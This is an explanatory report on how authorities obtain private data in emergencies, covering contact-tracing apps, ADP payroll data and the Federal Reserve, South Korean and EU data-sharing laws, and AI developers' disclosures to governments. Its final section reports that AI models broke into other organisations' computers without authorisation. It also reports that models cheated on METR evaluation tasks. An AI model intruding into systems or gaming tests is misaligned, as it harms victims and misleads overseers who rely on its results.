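The public health argument is that the terms deprived health authorities of information they needed and left the decision to two companies. An authority using the companies' system could not see where infections were happening or which contacts mattered most. In April 2021 the companies blocked an update to the NHS app that would have asked people who tested positive to upload a list of the pubs and restaurants where they had checked in, so that the government could warn other customers faster. Sharing the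 list would have been voluntary, but the terms banned any collection of location data, so ministers had to release the app without the feature.

Those who favoured the terms could answer that the NHS still learned a good deal from its app, which sent back anonymous totals of warnings and positive tests. Wymant and colleagues needed these totals to make their first estimate. More detailed data does not always help officials. Balsari and colleagues observe that researchers pressed for finer mobility data while health officials mostly needed clear advice.

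This answer is weaker when it relies on the poor performance of the British and French central apps. They worked badly on iPhones because of a limit that Apple lifted only for apps that used its own design. Apple reasonably feared that if it made an exception for France, less democratic governments would demand the same. But because Apple refused, nobody knows how well a central app would have worked with full access to the phone.

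## Payroll records and the Federal Reserve

In March 2020, phone data could show that fewer people were travelling to work, but not whether they still had jobs. The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates partly to keep employment high, saw the job losses early through payroll records. ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers, gave the Fed's economists weekly records for free. It stopped doing so in 2025, weeks before a government shutdown halted the official employment figures.

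### Why the official count came late

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers about the week that contains the 12th of each month. In March 2020 that week ended on the 14th, before most states closed businesses, so the survey found a fall of only about 1 million private jobs. The next survey week was in mid-April, and BLS published the results in early May. The monthly figures therefore did not reflect layoffs made on 20 March until about seven weeks later.

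The first published figure is also provisional. Employers have three months to answer the survey. Fed governor Christopher Waller (2025) said in his speech *Let's Get on With It* that only about 60 per cent now answer in the first month, down from 75 per cent a decade earlier, although about 95 per cent eventually answer. BLS also uses a model to estimate jobs at businesses that have just opened or closed, because full records of them arrive much later. The model is built on normal years, so it works poorly when thousands of restaurants shut in the same week.

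States counted new claims for unemployment benefits every week, and the surge in late March 2020 gave the Fed an official warning that the job market was deteriorating sharply. But a claim is only an application for benefits and doesn't always correspond to a lost job. The counts also don't show how far employers' payrolls have shrunk or which employers have closed.

### From payslips to a national estimate

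ADP processed pay for about 26 million American workers, roughly 20 per cent of private employment. In *The US Labor Market during the Beginning of the Pandemic Recession* (2020), Cajner, Crane and colleagues used ADP's records to follow employment week by week. Five of the eight co-authors worked at the Federal Reserve and one at ADP. They had one file on businesses and one on individual workers, both without names. The business file gave the number of people each employer had paid and the number still on its books, including those on unpaid leave or temporary layoff.

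Manufacturers and large companies are slightly overrepresented among ADP's clients, so the economists weighted the records to give each industry and size group the same share of employment as in Census Bureau statistics. Suppose restaurants employ 10 per cent of private workers but only 5 per cent of those on ADP's payrolls. If restaurants cut 60 per cent of their staff and everyone else cuts 15 per cent, the raw records show a fall of 17.25 per cent. Giving restaurants their true weight raises the figure to 19.5 per cent. But weighting cannot correct for differences within a group. If the restaurants that use ADP are financially stronger than the rest, the estimated fall will still be too small.

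Most of ADP's clients pay their staff every two weeks. If an employer had no payroll in a given week, the economists used the figure from its next payroll. They also averaged the results over two weeks to smooth out the pay cycle. The newest weekly estimates were therefore slightly out of date.

The ADP estimates were still much faster than the official survey. Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist writing for the IMF (2025), cites a review by Fed staff that found the internal ADP estimates showed large job losses in late March, more than a month before the official report did. Outsiders had to wait longer, as the first version of the paper by Cajner and colleagues is dated 6 May. It put the fall in employment at about 22 per cent between mid-February and mid-April.

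ADP's records were useful to the Fed because they showed how deep the recession was and who was losing work. The Fed did not need them to decide to cut its main interest rate almost to zero, which it had already done on 15 March.

### Who lost their jobs

In the later version of the paper, the number of people receiving pay fell by 20.6 per cent between mid-February and late April. By late June it had recovered to about 13 per cent below its February level. Businesses that had stopped paying anyone accounted for about 30 per cent of the fall up to mid-April. By 18 April, employers with fewer than 50 workers had cut paid employment by more than a quarter, and larger ones by 15 to 20 per cent.

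By mid-April, more than 35 per cent of workers in the lowest-paid fifth had lost their jobs, at least temporarily, compared with 9 per cent in the highest-paid fifth. Employment in the lowest-paid group was still down 20 per cent in late June.

Average wages were misleading because low-paid workers lost their jobs at a higher rate than others. The average rose by more than 6 per cent between February and April, as if employers were competing for staff. Suppose ten workers earn $15 an hour and ten earn $45, for an average of $30. If four of the low-paid workers and one of the high-paid ones lose their jobs, the average rises to $33 although nobody has had a raise. ADP's worker file, unlike employers' totals, let the economists follow the same people over time. It showed that their basic pay had hardly changed, and that nearly 7 million people who kept their jobs took a pay cut between March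 and June.

### How close the estimates came

BLS later published its own figures for the same weeks. The table shows the monthly change in private-sector jobs, in millions, not seasonally adjusted.

| Month in 2020 | BLS survey | ADP, people paid | ADP, people on the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| April | −18.9 | −23.9 | −13.1 |
| May | +3.7 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| June | +5.4 | +5.3 | +4.4 |

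Cajner and colleagues call the two sources broadly consistent, which is fair for the timing and direction of the job losses but not for their size. ADP's count of people paid fell by 5 million more than the official BLS figure in April. By June the total loss was still 16.0 million on ADP's count, compared with 10.8 million on the BLS's. Part of the difference might come from employers that stopped using ADP, since a lost client can look like a closed business. An official who relied on the ADP estimate would have known early that employment was collapsing but, if the BLS figure was right, would have overestimated April's loss by about a quarter.

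Official figures showed a loss of about 750,000 jobs in the first eight months of 2008, which BLS later revised to 1.5 million. In *Data-Dependent Monetary Policy in an Evolving Economy*, Jerome Powell (2019), then the Fed's chair, told business economists that the ADP measure, had it existed, would have been much closer to the revised figure. But a footnote to his speech gives the ADP estimate as about 1 million, which would have closed only a third of the gap. The measure would have been a useful warning in 2008, though a weaker one than he suggested. It would not have been weekly either, because ADP's weekly records begin in July 2009.

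### A free and informal source

Powell said in October 2019 that the collaboration had begun "several years ago". The Wall Street Journal, in a report quoted in MishTalk's *Flying Blind*, said the Fed had access by 2018 at the latest. ADP charged nothing, according to *The Fed just lost a key data feed on the job market* (Roytburg, 2025), and the records reached the Fed about a week after the payrolls they described.

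In practice, the Fed could publish a good deal. Its economists released research papers, and the minutes of its policy meetings described the ADP figures in general terms as late as 2023. ADP reviewed the 2020 paper before publication to protect its clients' privacy and keep out proprietary information. The underlying records stayed private, so other economists could not check the Fed's weekly estimates. Sahm considers this a particular problem for a central bank, which is supposed to explain its decisions to the public.

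These terms suited both sides while ADP was willing to share its data. The Fed got a detailed source for free, and ADP could point to an important user of its data. But nothing in the public record suggests that ADP had promised to supply the data for any fixed period or to give notice before it stopped.

### The footnote and the withdrawal

On 28 August 2025 Waller argued in Miami that the Fed should cut interest rates because the labour market was weakening. He mentioned in a footnote that he also looked at weekly figures Fed staff maintained in collaboration with ADP. He added that preliminary estimates for the weeks after the latest official survey showed "continued deterioration".

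ADP stopped sending the data shortly afterwards, though the exact date is not public. The public learned of it only in late October, when David Dayen first reported it in The American Prospect, followed by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) also confirmed that ADP had suspended the Fed's access.

ADP has not explained its decision. Dayen's sources said the company was unhappy that Waller had disclosed the collaboration, perhaps because other clients did not know about it. That explanation fits the timing, but the arrangement had been public since Powell's speech six years earlier. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, said on television on 1 October that "it wasn't a secret".

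Waller's use of the figures may have been what was new. He not only said that the Fed had ADP's data but also reported what they showed for recent weeks, in support of a rate cut. About a week later, ADP published its own monthly report, which showed the slowdown he had described, according to the news agency Interfax. He had in effect previewed ADP's product, which could have annoyed the company even if it did not object to people knowing about the collaboration.

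Erica Groshen, a former head of BLS, offered Roytburg several other possibilities. ADP might have found a fault in its method and wanted to correct it first. Investors might have asked why ADP was giving valuable data away, or the company might have worried that people would think it was influencing interest rates. A serious fault seems the least likely of these, because ADP kept publishing monthly figures and soon added weekly ones.

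### What the shutdown took away

The federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, and BLS suspended most of its releases. It did not publish the September jobs report, due that week, although Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) wrote in a letter to ADP that it had already collected and processed the data. Dayen reported later that month that BLS had collected no data for the October report. The government brought some staff back to publish the September inflation figures, which it needed to set Social Security payments. States still counted unemployment claims, but the federal government was not publishing the national total.

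The Fed had lost its best private source on employment shortly before it lost the official one. People who had seen a letter from Powell to ADP told Dayen that it asked for the data back. One of them detected a "whiff of desperation". The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October that his efforts had failed so far. The Fed declined to comment.

Powell was calmer in public, saying in mid-October that state claims and private data still gave a plausible picture of the labour market, but that private data worked better as a supplement to official statistics than as the main source. Waller was also still citing ADP's published figures as evidence that the job market was weakening, although he said of private sources that "they’re not really representative", according to Bloomberg's *Waller Says Job Market Biggest Concern, Payrolls Likely Negative* (2025).

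The private estimates for September show why both men were cautious. ADP estimated a loss of 32,000 jobs, while the investment firm Carlyle estimated a gain of 17,000 and the data company Revelio a gain of 60,000. The Fed had no official figure to compare them with, so it could not tell which was most accurate.

Private estimates also depend on official data. The Chicago Fed had just launched a forecast of the unemployment rate that combined private and government data, but one of its main inputs was a household survey that the shutdown had stopped. Payroll records must be weighted using official counts of employment by industry and firm size to make them representative. Old weights are adequate for a few months, but the private estimates become less reliable the longer the official counts stop.

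### ADP's interests and its public series

ADP earns its money by running payrolls for employers, who share their workers' pay records so that it can pay people correctly. These clients could reasonably object if the records were used in debates about interest rates. Removing names protects individuals, but may not satisfy a client who dislikes the arrangement. Axios suggested that someone at ADP was worried about its relationships with clients. If so, the company had little to gain by taking the risk, because the Fed did not pay it.

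ADP also has its own monthly employment report to promote. It has published the report for nearly two decades and relaunched it in 2022 with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, saying that it wanted to inform business leaders, academics and economists. The report draws on data covering more than 26 million employees, according to ADP (2022). It is free and brings the company publicity, which is worth less if investors suspect that the Fed is getting better data. On the television programme where Richardson denied any secret, one presenter asked her what the Fed knew that everyone else didn't.

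ADP began publishing weekly figures on 28 October 2025, the day after Warren urged it in a letter to make its data public. ADP could hardly have developed a new statistical series overnight in response. Richardson said she had been thinking about one since joining the company five years earlier, but she declined to explain the break with the Fed (Pickert, 2025, *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed*).

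The public series replaces only part of what the Fed lost:

| | Data the Fed received | Public weekly series |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | About one week | Two weeks |
| Contents | Records from which staff built their own estimates | Average change in private employment over four weeks |
| Detail | Employer's size and industry; workers' wages in the research files | One national figure |
| Who can see it | Fed staff | Everyone |

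A four-week average removes noise in a normal month, but in a crisis it understates the first job losses. If employment is steady for three weeks and then falls by 4 million in the fourth, the series shows an average loss of 1 million, a week later than the Fed would have seen the drop in the old data. It would also not show that low-paid workers were losing their jobs four times as often as high-paid ones. But anyone can now quote the weekly figure and compare it with the official count, which partly addresses Sahm's complaint about secrecy.

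ADP was still publishing the series more than a year after the break (ADP, 2026), and neither the company nor the Fed appears to have announced that the old access has resumed. ADP has continued to make the case for private data, and ADP Research's *Private canaries* describes a paper suggesting that such data might have justified an earlier quarter-point rate cut in the summer of 2025. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Fed policymakers also disagreed about inflation, which payroll records could not settle. In June 2025 their forecasts for that year's inflation ranged from 2.5 to 3.3 per cent, according to slides from the San Francisco Fed.

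Apple and Google ended their mobility reports as the pandemic emergency was fading, whereas ADP withdrew just before its data became much harder to replace. The Fed buys its mortgage databases, and a similar contract with ADP could have included a notice period or guaranteed access during a government shutdown. ADP might have refused those terms, or raised the price once it saw how much the Fed wanted the data. But the Fed would at least have learned that in an ordinary year, when it had time to approach other payroll companies.

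## Laws that compel firms to share data in an emergency

No law required ADP to give data to the Federal Reserve, so the company could stop whenever it chose. When COVID-19 reached South Korea, a law passed after an earlier epidemic already required phone operators and card companies to give health investigators the records of infected people. The European Union adopted a broader law in 2023, after the worst of the pandemic had passed. It covers almost any private firm but sets many more conditions on what an authority may request.

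### What South Korea changed after MERS

South Korea confirmed its first case of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by another coronavirus, on 20 May 2015. *Infectious disease-related laws* (2017), a study in the journal Epidemiology and Health, found that health authorities responded with many measures that the law did not authorise. The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) also had no power to tell the public which hospitals the patients had visited, according to *Preparing for the Pandemic (2015-2020)*, a case study from the KDI School, a Korean school of public policy.

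The English text of South Korea's *Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act* (2020) lists three amendments in 2015, the first on 6 July, less than seven weeks after the country's first MERS case. A new Article 76-2 let the health minister or the head of KCDC demand information about patients and people likely to have caught the disease. Hospitals, pharmacies, companies and public bodies had to supply names, addresses, telephone numbers and medical records, and a decree added card payments and camera footage. The minister could obtain a phone's location through the police, who could require the operator to supply it despite the laws that normally protect such records. Officials had to tell the people concerned, use the information only to control infection and destroy it afterwards. Another new article required the government to publish patients' movements during a serious outbreak.

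Officials also practised using some of this data. In the year after MERS, KCDC began a pilot that used operators' roaming records to see which customers were visiting countries with outbreaks, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to use telco data to monitor infectious diseases*. During COVID-19, KCDC used roaming records to identify and monitor people arriving from high-risk regions.

### From a positive test to a list of contacts

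Investigators had a practical reason for wanting records from companies. Patients forget where they have been, and some lie about it. *Perceived usefulness of COVID-19 tools for contact tracing among contact tracers*, a Korean study, explains that each investigation begins with an interview and that records of phone locations, card payments and medical visits help to check the answers. Gathering these for every patient became a heavy workload when cases peaked. KCDC and the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport therefore built the Epidemic Investigation Support System, which went into use in March 2020. An investigation with the system works roughly as follows:

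1. An investigator interviews the patient about symptoms, movements and contacts.
2. The investigator uses the system to request the patient's phone locations and card payments for the relevant days. The police handle the location request.
3. Phone operators and card companies send the records, and the system combines them into a likely route.
4. The investigator compares the route with the interview and asks the patient about any differences.
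5. At places where the patient may have infected others, the team watches camera footage and questions staff to find out who was close enough.
6. Health officials contact those people and arrange tests or quarantine.

Suppose a patient says he went straight home on Tuesday, but his card was used to pay for a restaurant meal at 19:40 and his phone stayed nearby until 21:00. The investigator then knows which restaurant to call and which hours of footage to watch. The footage might show two people at his table and a third next to it, none of whom appear in his phone or card records.

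The Korean government reported that its own system cut the time needed to reconstruct a route from about a day to minutes. Any time saved was in the second and third steps, and someone still had to watch the footage and talk to people.

By 12 July 2021 South Korea had recorded 169,146 cases and had failed to establish the route of infection for 36,206 (21.4 per cent). *COVID-19 Case Tracking System in Quarantine Policy* compares this with 60.9 per cent in Japan, where the government was much more reluctant to collect personal data, and attributes much of the difference to the Korean system. The comparison does not show how much the phone and card records contributed, because the two countries also differed in how they tested and traced people. A country with fewer cases per investigator can also trace the source of a larger share of them.

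### The Itaewon cell-tower records

In early May 2020, an outbreak spread through nightclubs in Itaewon, a district of Seoul. Clubs were supposed to keep visitor lists, but the handwritten entries proved unreliable. Investigators did not know who most of the visitors were, so they had to start with the clubs and work out who had been there, instead of starting with a patient and asking where that person had been.

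Phone operators gave the authorities the details of thousands of people whose phones had connected to cell towers around the clubs. According to Covid and Constitutionalism, a database of court rulings, the data included the names, addresses, telephone numbers and locations of people who had spent more than 30 minutes in the area. Health officials could then urge everyone on the list to get tested. But a tower serves whole streets, so the authorities inevitably also collected personal details about many people who had never entered a club and had been eating nearby or visiting friends.

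One person challenged this in the Constitutional Court, which rejected the complaint on 25 April 2024. The ruling helps to settle what the government may do in the next epidemic, but it came almost four years after the outbreak, too late to have prevented the collection or use of the data even if the complainant had won.

Publishing patients' routes did more visible harm. Early in the pandemic, local governments often listed a patient's age, sex and movements in enough detail for neighbours and internet users to guess who it was. Some patients faced mockery and rumours of affairs. In March 2020 the National Human Rights Commission objected that the authorities were disclosing more than they needed to, and KCDC told local governments to leave out details that could identify someone. Officials could have used the same records to find contacts without publishing so much.

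In June 2020 the health ministry introduced KI-Pass, which logged visitors to nightclubs and other high-risk places by scanning a QR code on their phones. It gave investigators a list of who had entered a building, which is much more useful than a list of who had been near a cell tower. No company had been recording who entered these places, so the government required a new record.

### Who may request data under the EU Data Act

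In February 2020, weeks before Europe's first lockdowns, an expert group advised the European Commission on how governments could get access to private data. In Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?*, Stefaan Verhulst, who sat on the group, recalls that it proposed national bodies to oversee such sharing and "data stewards" inside organisations to arrange it. These arrangements were meant to be permanent. During the pandemic, the Commission had to rely on goodwill when it asked mobile operators for their data. It proposed the Data Act in 2022, and the law has applied since 12 September 2025, about five and a half years after that request.

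Chapter V of the EU's Data Act lets national, regional and local authorities, the European Commission, the European Central Bank and other EU bodies obtain data from firms if they show an "exceptional need", which can arise in two ways.

| | Public emergency | Another specific task set by law |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority must show | It cannot get the data by other means in time and on equivalent terms | It cannot do the task without the data and has tried all other means, including buying at market rates |
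| Data it may request | Non-personal data; personal data only if those are insufficient | Non-personal data only |
| Firms covered | All sizes | Medium-sized and large |
| Time to refuse or seek changes | 5 working days | 30 working days |
| Price | Free, but small firms may claim compensation | Costs plus a reasonable margin |

A public emergency can be an epidemic, a natural disaster or a major cyberattack, but the authorities must have officially determined or declared it. The definition also mentions threats to financial stability, so a banking crisis could qualify. But American officials who wanted servicers' records in mid-2007 could not have cited a declared emergency. They also needed the figures every month, and the Act leaves such regular needs to ordinary reporting rules.

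Article 1 of the Data Act applies Chapter V to "any private sector data". Some law firms, including Taylor Wessing, describe the chapter as a right to data from connected products, such as cars and smart meters, but that description fits other parts of the Act. A company might still dispute whether it is a data holder, which the Act defines as someone with the right or obligation to use and make available data. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* notes that critics call this definition circular.

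### A request to a phone operator

Suppose a new virus is spreading and a member state has declared a public health emergency. Its health institute wants to know how many people travel between the country's 400 municipalities each day. A phone company has the records but has declined to share them.

Article 15 requires the institute to show that it needs the data to respond to the emergency and cannot get them elsewhere in time. The operator's refusal helps to prove this, but the institute's case would be weaker if a rival operator had offered similar figures.

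The institute then writes a request under Article 17. The request must specify the data, state what the institute will use them for and for how long, explain why it chose this operator, and set a deadline for delivery. It must also warn the operator of the penalties for not complying. A national data coordinator publishes the request online unless publication would endanger public security.

The institute should ask for totals, because Article 17 allows personal data only if non-personal data are not enough. Even totals can reveal individuals' movements, because 400 municipalities have 159,600 one-way routes between them, and on many of these only a handful of people will travel on a given day. The operator would have to combine or remove these small figures to protect its customers. If the institute wanted the movements of individual phones, it would have to notify the data protection authority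 and show that totals could not answer its question. EU privacy law would prevail in any conflict with the Data Act, and it generally lets operators use location data only with the customer's consent or in anonymous form. In South Korea, by contrast, the epidemic law takes precedence over the location privacy rules.

Article 18 gives the operator a week to refuse the request or ask for changes. It may do either if it does not control the data, if another authority has already requested them for the same purpose and has not reported deleting them, or if the request breaks the rules in Article 17. If the institute had asked for two years of hourly figures, for example, the operator could object that this was disproportionate to the need, and the two might settle on three months of daily figures. If they cannot agree, a national regulator decides. If the operator is based in another member state,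 the regulator there examines the request first and may reject it before it reaches the operator.

The five-day limit applies to objections, and the Act sets no fixed deadline for delivering the data. The operator must supply it "without undue delay", which leaves room for disagreement about how long the work should take.

In an emergency, a large operator receives no payment for its data, though it can ask the institute to thank it publicly. Under Articles 19 and 21, the institute may use the data only for a compatible purpose and must delete them when it no longer needs them. It may share them with non-profit researchers if it tells the operator, and the researchers may keep their copy for up to six months longer than the institute. Neither the institute nor the researchers may use the data to develop a connected product or service that competes with the operator's.

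If the institute wanted the same figures for another task after the emergency, it would first have to try to buy them and to show that it could not get them in time under existing laws or a new one. The operator would have six weeks to object. If supplying the data cost the operator €50,000 and a reasonable margin were 10 per cent, the institute would pay €55,000.

### The objections and the Digital Omnibus

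Businesses complained that "exceptional need" was too broad. The law firm Bird & Bird calls the duty "uncomfortably vague". The complaint is partly justified, because many public tasks have a basis in law. But authorities must first exhaust every alternative, including new legislation, so few would find the second route an easy way to get data.

Firms also worry about trade secrets. The Act requires them to disclose secrets only where strictly necessary, and only after the authority has put safeguards in place. These rules reasonably address the concern when the authority has good security, but HHS's experience with its hospital data platform shows that an agency in a hurry can easily skip the checks.

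The Act's preamble justifies free access in emergencies by arguing that the cost to business should be small, because emergencies are rare and do not always require firms' data. This is true for a phone operator, which makes its money from calls, but less so for a data vendor such as SafeGraph, which sells data and may find its best customers during an emergency. The vendor could argue that an authority able to buy a licence has another way to get the data, but the Act does not specify whether an expensive licence counts as "equivalent conditions".

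In November 2025 the Commission proposed to narrow the duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. A new Article 15a would replace both routes with a single one, which authorities could use only to respond to a public emergency, mitigate it or support recovery from it. They could no longer use Chapter V for routine statistics. Under a compromise text that governments discussed in 2026, small firms would not have to supply data for recovery. Article 20 already gives these firms a right to compensation in emergencies, although National Law Review describes that right as new.

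Verhulst reports that the Commission expects the narrower duty to save data holders €20 million, a small sum across the whole EU. He argues that it would leave governments able to demand data in an emergency but without the lasting arrangements his group recommended. He founded an organisation that trains data stewards, so he has a stake in those arrangements. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups without that stake, also warns that the change could make the mechanism ineffective for public-interest uses outside a crisis, while leaving authorities free to interpret "emergency" broadly.

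The earlier cases support the critics on timing. Officials need to learn what a data set means before they rely on it in a crisis, and a power that applies only in emergencies gives them no chance to do so. Still, the second route in the current law is so hard to use that losing it may change little.

The Omnibus was still a proposal in mid-November 2026, so the original Chapter V remained in force. Governments were due to agree on a position in June 2026, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Czech technology association AAVIT. The governments reached agreement on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains that talks on the final text must wait until the European Parliament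 adopts its own position.

It is unclear whether any authority has made a request under Chapter V. The Act requires authorities to publish their requests, but neither Verhulst nor National Law Review mentions one when discussing how the power should change. If no authority has used the power, the EU may restrict it before anyone knows what a request costs a firm or how long the data take to arrive.

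### What a legal duty can change

A legal duty to share data is most useful when firms would otherwise refuse, charge for the data or stop supplying them. An operator in the EU can contest a request only for the reasons listed in the Act, and it cannot charge for emergency data or stop supplying them because its lawyers have become worried. A duty can also help a willing firm, which can tell angry customers that the law required it to share the data. But a duty removes only the obstacles that companies create, and when the World Bank sought phone records, the main obstacle was often a government.

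Chapter V would have helped the European Central Bank only a little if the bank had been in the Federal Reserve's position when ADP withdrew. The bank could have requested employment totals without workers' names, but a government shutdown is not obviously a public emergency. It would therefore have had to use the second route, which meant offering to buy the data and then giving the company up to 30 working days to object. The Omnibus would remove this second route.

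These laws also apply only to records that already exist. Article 17 limits a request to data that the firm controls when it receives the request, so an authority could not use it to make an operator start recording something new or to obtain results from a test that an AI developer had never run. Laboratories under the American mandate similarly could not report details that clinics had left blank. A firm that expects awkward requests might even keep less data.

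A legal duty to share data also does not make different firms' records comparable. In a country with three phone operators, an authority would need to make three requests to cover the market, and each operator might define a journey differently. The authority can describe what it wants, but to write a good description it must already know the data well, as the OCC learned from its order to the banks. Under Chapter V, an authority would have to delete the data after the emergency, so its staff could not use them to build up a history or practise for the next emergency.

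Even when the law compels companies to share data, some information has to come from people. In June 2022 South Korea extended its tracing system to mpox, a disease that often spreads through sex. *Detecting mpox infection in the early epidemic* describes how investigators obtained a patient's phone, card and medical records but still assigned one interviewer to speak with her alone, because they had to ask about sexual contacts. The same problem had arisen in Itaewon, where several of the clubs were popular with gay men and many visitors feared being outed. Seoul could get their names from phone operators, but it also offered anonymous tests to persuade them to come forward.

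## What AI developers know about their models and what governments can see

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, run most of the tests on those models and keep most of the results. In the summer of 2026, several disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers without authorisation. Until then, governments had relied mainly on developers' goodwill. Some have since turned to the law.

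### What a developer holds

Capability information is knowledge of what a model can do. Some of it comes from developers' own tests, such as tests of whether a model can find security flaws in software or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers publish some of these results when they release a model.

AI developers also have models that no outsider has used. The OpenAI model that got into an Australian government website in June 2026 was one of these, and it lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government that examines only products on sale may therefore be months behind the developers.

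Developers also know how much of their own programming and research they delegate to their models, and they keep logs of what the models did in training and tests. When OpenAI searched its logs for incidents that summer, the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

A mortgage servicer knows that a payment is late on the day it fails to arrive. By contrast, OpenAI had logs of the Australian break-in from June but learned of it only in August, because nobody had looked. Test results take more work, since someone has to think of the test and run it. Failures are also weaker evidence than successes, because a model that fails under one set of conditions may succeed under another. Suppose a developer gives a model an hour to break into a mock company network, and it fails ten times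 out of ten. An outside tester who allows it a day and better software may see it succeed three times. The developer's report of no successes would be honest, but a regulator would be wrong to take it as proof of safety.

An agency with access to an AI model can run tests that the developer never considered. Governments had no such option with mortgages, because a bank supervisor who visited a servicer could only read the servicer's file. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a public model may refuse to write an attack program even if it is able to, and the tester would not learn how capable it is.

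Testing a model does not show how its developer uses it or what the model did last month. A government still needs the developer's records or another source for those facts.

| Information | Who has it | What a government could do without the developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the developer's tests | The developer | Run its own tests, given access to the model |
| What an unreleased model can do | The developer, and only in part | Nothing until the developer grants access |
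| How the developer uses its models | The developer | Question employees or hear from whistleblowers |
| Incidents | The developer and sometimes the victim | Search the victim's records |

### How scoring changes the result

The same test can produce very different results depending on how it is scored. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated.

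An evaluator can count a cheating attempt as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success, and each option gives a higher estimate than the one before. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It completes eight honestly, fails six and cheats on the other six. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure (8 of 20), 57 per cent if the cheating attempts are left out (8 of 14) and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success (14 of 20). The model's horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

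Each rule has some merit. A model that cheats might have been able to do the work honestly, but a customer who needed the work still doesn't have it. METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so only the lowest of the three figures is in the range it trusted. An official who saw only one figure in a company's announcement would not have known that the highest was more than 20 times the lowest.

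In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. Like HOPE NOW's count of borrowers helped, the figure depends on the industry's own definition, in this case of what it means to "lead" a piece of work. If the ratings were too generous by the same proportion in both months, the 26 per cent figure would be too high but the growth rate would be correct. An outsider could check this only by rating a sample of the same work, which would require access to Anthropic's records.

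### Testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 and part of the government's science ministry, has no legal power to demand a model, so it tests those that developers agree to provide. Yet in May 2026 it was the only European authority that had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. OpenAI had just volunteered its own GPT-5.5 Cyber to the Commission. Unlike Britain, the EU had a comprehensive AI law, but the powers to enforce it against model developers did not start until August.

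The United States briefly required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make them tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished a rule that would have required the reports every quarter.

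The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) continued to test AI models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026. Meta was not among the five companies. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI had no permanent basis in law and that bills to give it one had not passed.

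Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary channel. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or approval for a model. Security agencies build a secret benchmark for hacking ability. If a model scores above the threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

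The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. It suggests adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers. The government finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

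The centre that does much of this testing has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report published in Spanish by América TeVé. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor left after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on models. In the autumn, the administration renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

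CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three of the agency's senior officials were to move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the agency more money. Either way, what the agency learns about a model no longer reaches the public, and officials elsewhere may not see it either.

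### What the laws and the accord require

The obligations in force or about to take effect differ most in how quickly a developer must report and what it risks if it doesn't.

| | What developers owe | To whom | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tests, risk assessments, incident reports, and documents on request | The Commission's AI Office | Incidents without undue delay; documents by the date in the request | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
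| California | A published safety framework, incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Mainly the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries normally every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
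| US and UK testing agreements | Access to models | The two testing bodies | As agreed | None |
| White House accord | Internal checks, outside audits and board reviews | No public authority | No deadline | None |

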